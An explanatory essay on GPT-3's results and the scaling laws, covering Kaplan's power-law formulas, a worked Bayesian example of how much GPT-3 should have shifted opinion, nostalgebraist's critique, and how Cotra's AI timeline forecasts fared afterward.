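GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, supported both optimists and pessimists about scaling. Yonatan Bisk and others had argued earlier in 2020 that scaling was reaching its limits, because a recent doubling in model size had added only 1.5 points. Brown and colleagues answered that GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 8 points above the previous record. But the gains from each doubling had kept shrinking, as pessimists expected. GPT-2's last doubling had added 3.1 points,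 while the seven doublings within the GPT-3 family, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, added an average of 1.8 points each. GPT-3 then reached 86.4% when the prompt included examples, which made it clear that the answer was a single word ending the sentence. For the smallest model, the same examples lowered the score by about 20 points.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI published a formula for how much larger models would improve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2, on an enlarged WebText. They measured each model's loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, so a perplexity of 10 is a loss of 2.3. With enough text and training time, the loss L of a model with N parameters followed a simple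 curve:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−0.076) or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The large constant depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. Each law holds only when the other two quantities aren't limiting the model's performance.

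A reader could use these formulas to forecast the loss of a model that nobody had described yet. The first formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters (a perplexity of about 10) and 1.60 for 175 billion (about 5). It assumes that a model is trained until it stops improving, which GPT-3 wasn't, so the formula for computing power is the fairer test. That formula gives a loss of about 1.76 for the computing power used to train GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen estimated the actual loss at about 1.73. The match is partly luck, because the test texts differed, but Brown and colleagues also reported at most a slight departure from the predicted curve over a hundredfold increase in computing power.

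Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss. That seems to be a mistake over units, because the 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits and the 1.73 for GPT-3 is in natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, the correction helps Branwen's case. Branwen projected that another hundredfold to thousandfold increase in computing power would cut the loss by roughly 30% more, and worried that this was a smaller step than the last, when it would have been slightly larger.

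The laws also gave developers a rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a laboratory with ten times the computing power should train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the size of models like GPT-3 to this advice. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) recounts that Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule in 2022, finding that text should grow in proportion to parameters. By the corrected rule, GPT-3, with fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter, was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

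Nobody could derive the scaling laws from theory, and researchers still can't explain why loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly. They estimated that their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

Most importantly, the scaling laws predict loss, not abilities. The formula for L(N) doesn't show at what size a model will learn to add. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". In two-digit addition, for example, accuracy jumped from 12% to 56% and then to 100% as models grew, while the loss fell smoothly.

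### Why a confirmed forecast counts for more

GPT-3 extended the evidence on scale to a much larger model. OpenAI had already tested four sizes of GPT-2 in 2019, the largest about 13 times the size of the smallest, and GPT-3 was about 117 times the size of the largest GPT-2. The popular explanation that GPT-3 had its effect by adding a second data point therefore understates the evidence from 2019.

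The wide gap between the two models matters because people disagreed about how large a model could get before its loss stopped following the trend. Branwen had expected GPT-3 to have about 100 billion parameters. He thought the returns at that size might no longer justify building larger models, because several large models released after GPT-2 seemed to be doing worse than the trend. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its loss still followed the trend. Seeing a prediction like this fail is a better reason to change your mind than reading GPT-2's impressive unicorn story with no prior expectation.

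The forecast was less independent of GPT-3 than it looks. Kaplan and several colleagues co-wrote both the scaling laws paper and the GPT-3 paper, and OpenAI may already have been training GPT-3 when it published the laws. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have published them so confidently if early results had been bad. Still, it published the prediction before the GPT-3 results, and GPT-2 had no such public forecast.

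GPT-3's loss confirmed a forecast, but its arithmetic and its ability to pick up tasks from examples also impressed people. Those abilities were surprises, as GPT-2's translations had been.

### How far should GPT-3 have moved anyone?

An invented example helps show how much of the reaction the evidence justified. Suppose that, before GPT-2, someone gives a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) to the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple neural networks become generally capable when developers make them much larger and train them on much more data. They judge GPT-2's results to be twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so their odds become 2 to 9, or 18%. They judge GPT-3's results to be seven times as likely, perhaps because they would have given those results a 70% chance if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Their odds become 14 to 9, or 61%.

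Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| What changes | After GPT-2 | After GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 61% |
| They start at 1% | 2% | 12% |
| They start at 30% | 46% | 86% |
| GPT-2 is no evidence either way | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-3 is only twice as likely | 18% | 31% |
| GPT-3 is no evidence either way | 18% | 18% |

The final probability depends mostly on the starting probability and the factor of seven. The factor of two for GPT-2 matters less, although it still accounts for 17 of the final 61 percentage points.

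The example also shows how GPT-3 can shift a person's opinion much more than the difference in evidence would suggest. GPT-2 raised this person's probability by 8 points and GPT-3 raised it by 43, about five times as much. But GPT-3 supplied only about three times as much evidence, measured in doublings of the odds, since a factor of two is one doubling and a factor of seven is almost three. The same evidence moves a probability further when it is near 50% than when it is near zero. Someone who barely changed their mind in 2019 may have weighed GPT-2 correctly but started from a low probability.

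The factor of seven is easy to dispute. It has to apply to someone who already knows about GPT-2, because the two models came from the same laboratory and used the same method, so any doubt about the method applies to both. It should be smaller for anyone who read Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020 and believed them. Such a reader already expected GPT-3's low loss and should have changed their opinion partly then, so only the new abilities were left to react to in May. For someone who thinks GPT-3 had no new abilities, the factor is close to one.

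### Did GPT-3 have new abilities?

The blogger nostalgebraist, writing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, made the best case against the enthusiasts' view. The blogger agreed that loss would keep falling with size, that it might fall all the way to the limit, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities, but disagreed about how quickly models would get smarter. The laws for loss don't show whether a model must be ten times larger or 10¹⁰⁰ times larger to become noticeably smarter. Enthusiasts settled this by pointing out that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, so their whole argument rested on that comparison.

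According to nost, the comparison was unreliable because a prompt tests both whether the model can do a task and whether it can tell which task the writer wants. Larger models improve at both, but people credit the whole gain to ability. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned to continue texts by all sorts of people, including ignorant ones, so a model might know the right answer and still give a wrong one because it fits the text. The blogger cited experiments by the writer janus in which a clear instruction with no examples worked as well as a prompt full of them. On that view, examples mostly tell the model which task to do, and GPT-3 wasn't learning new tasks from them.

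In nost's view, fine-tuning would be a fairer test, because it trains the model directly to use whatever it has learned. Brown and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned GPT-3, but they had compared it with a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE and BERT-Large averaged 69.0. The blogger concluded that either GPT-3 was far more capable than prompting had shown, or making the model 500 times larger had added almost nothing. In nost's view, scaling had mostly "de-noised" abilities that small models already had.

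That is a strong objection to reading much into the SuperGLUE score, but BERT-Large and GPT-3 were given the tasks in different ways. BERT-Large had trained on about 125,000 labelled examples across the eight tasks, while GPT-3 was given 32 per task in its prompt and needed fewer than eight per task to beat BERT-Large's average. The GPT-2 team had set out to build a system that could take on a task without being rebuilt for it, and GPT-3 was the first model to get respectable scores that way on so many tasks. If general language ability includes doing new tasks on request, doing without the 125,000 examples was itself progress.

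Addition is harder for the blogger nost to explain. Given the same kind of examples, a model of GPT-2's size got 4.5% of two-digit sums right, while GPT-3 got 100%. The small model may have been able to add but misunderstood the request, though a question like "What is 48 plus 76?" leaves little room for confusion. Fine-tuning the small model on sums wouldn't show whether it could already add, because the training might teach it to. Nost thought this worry was mostly academic, since adjusting a tiny share of a network's parameters often works as well as adjusting all of them, which suggests that fine-tuning brings out abilities the network already has. That may be true of judging sentences but not of arithmetic.

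The blogger wrote the essay in July 2021 and posted it unfinished that November, by which time they no longer endorsed all of it. In a note added then, they corrected one claim, saying that a new method of tuning prompts automatically had made GPT-style models about as good as BERTs of similar size on SuperGLUE. This result supports the view that ordinary prompts understate what a model can do.

The essay's forecast has held up poorly. It predicted that future models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, AI systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds and a growing share of those that take hours. Developers had added other kinds of training by then, so this progress doesn't prove that size alone would have been enough,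 but it makes it hard to argue that the models of 2020 were only more polished versions of the models of 2019.

### A quiet release

GPT-3's stronger results did not impress most researchers at once, according to Branwen, who followed the subject closely. Branwen reported that the paper came out to "remarkably little interest from researchers", without a blog post from OpenAI or a press campaign, and that most of the public comments were dismissive. Five months later Branwen noted that no other laboratory had trained anything close to GPT-3's size, or even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's older Turing-NLG. Five months is a short time to fund and train such a model, so this shows that rivals weren't rushing, but not necessarily that they were unimpressed.

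The public noticed GPT-3 when OpenAI opened limited access to it in mid-2020 through an API, a service that lets people send prompts to a model running on the company's computers. Users soon got GPT-3 to write web code that could control a browser. Branwen thought the standard tests had hidden what was interesting about the model, because its scores on LAMBADA and Penn Treebank would not have led anyone to expect the jokes and programming tutorials it produced when people played with it.

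GPT-3 moved opinion more because of what its users could do. They could describe a task in English, add an example or two and get a usable result within seconds, without knowing how to program. To make GPT-2 play chess, Shawn Presser had to train it on chess games. Access alone can't explain GPT-3's greater influence, because GPT-2 was more open. Anyone could download the full GPT-2 from November 2019, whereas OpenAI chose who could use GPT-3 and never published its parameters.

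Readers who saw only GPT-3's writing would have noticed much less of a change from GPT-2. Brown and colleagues asked people in the United States whether short news articles were written by a person or a machine. Participants were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, 62% for the one closest to GPT-2 in size and 52% for GPT-3, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model of GPT-2's size already fooled people much of the time, so GPT-3's prose couldn't have shocked casual readers the way GPT-2's had in 2019.

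The lack of a dispute over withholding GPT-3 seems to have made less difference than one might think. The 2019 dispute over GPT-2 drew attention away from what the model could do, but it also made the model famous. GPT-3 arrived without a comparable dispute, and at first people hardly discussed it. Those who did look may have found it easier to focus on its abilities, but nothing in Branwen's account suggests there were many.

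Using a model seems to change minds even when it provides no new information. *Updating my AI timelines* describes how its author came to expect human-level AI sooner after trying ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and other language models. One kind of language problem that the author had expected to be a serious barrier turned out to be no harder than summarizing a document. The post attributes the change to "my own prior state of ignorance" rather than to major new abilities in ChatGPT. The author's own statistical model had already forecast human-level language models by 2030, and trusting it would have led to the same conclusion earlier.

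### What happened to the forecasts

The most detailed forecast from this period was by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She drafted it between about May 2019, three months after GPT-2, and July 2020, shortly after GPT-3. She wanted to estimate the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Cotra's method depended on the idea behind the scaling laws, that more computing power reliably yields better AI. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system, using several guesses from biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs. She then estimated how fast the available computing power was growing, allowing for better algorithms, and worked out when it would reach the required amount. Such a calculation would have had little support before there was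 evidence that ability tracks computing power. GPT-2 and GPT-3 provided that evidence, and GPT-3 gave the calculation a starting point of about 10²³ operations.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the probabilities of transformative AI in Cotra's report as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median at the time was about 2050. That is only about ten years earlier than the 2060 that conference authors gave in the 2019 survey, which used a different definition, even though Cotra had seen GPT-3 before she published. People could accept that scaling worked without expecting transformative AI soon, because how much scaling was needed was still an open question.

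In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. A change that large requires evidence about three times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by then as if it won't. In her post, *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, Cotra attributed most of the change to further thought and conversations, not to "events in the world", so she did not present it as a delayed reaction to GPT-3. One commenter pointed out that the report had relied on Kaplan's rule for how much text a model needs, which Hoffmann and colleagues had overturned a few months before the post.

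Forecasters on Metaculus don't seem to have changed their views much in 2020 either. The site's question about weakly general AI opened that January, before GPT-3 was released, but the large shifts, including the jump from 2057 to 2031, seem to have come in 2022 and after. By then several companies had larger models and, from late 2022, anyone could use a chatbot for free. GPT-3 probably persuaded some of the specialists who later built or forecast those systems, but broader opinion changed only after products became available.

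Six years on, Cotra's forecasting method looks right, but her date looks wrong. In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Scott Alexander credits her with foreseeing that progress would come from computing power and that spending on it would rise sharply. She had expected effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that means growth of about 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold.

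Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra had assumed they would improve about 30% a year, but they improved about threefold a year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than the study found, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a fixed, simple target. Later work suggested the opposite, because a field that has already solved an easy problem has less left to improve. When John Crox put measured figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, its median moved from 2043 to about 2030.

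Alexander blames this one number for most of the miss. A commenter suspected that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the answer had come out uncomfortably early. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study that existed and that her other inputs had mostly held up. The evidence doesn't rule out the commenter's suspicion, but Cotra had said that she spent the least time on algorithms, and she would probably not have volunteered that if she had chosen the number to please.

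Nostalgebraist had criticized that part of Cotra's report, but only in passing, while arguing mainly about whether chips would keep getting cheaper. Davidson made much the same error in 2023, three years after GPT-3 had made the trend public. Davidson's version allowed for AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, but it still assumed that effective computing power would grow far more slowly than it did. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, even 2043 seemed late, and most people who expected current methods to work gave dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.
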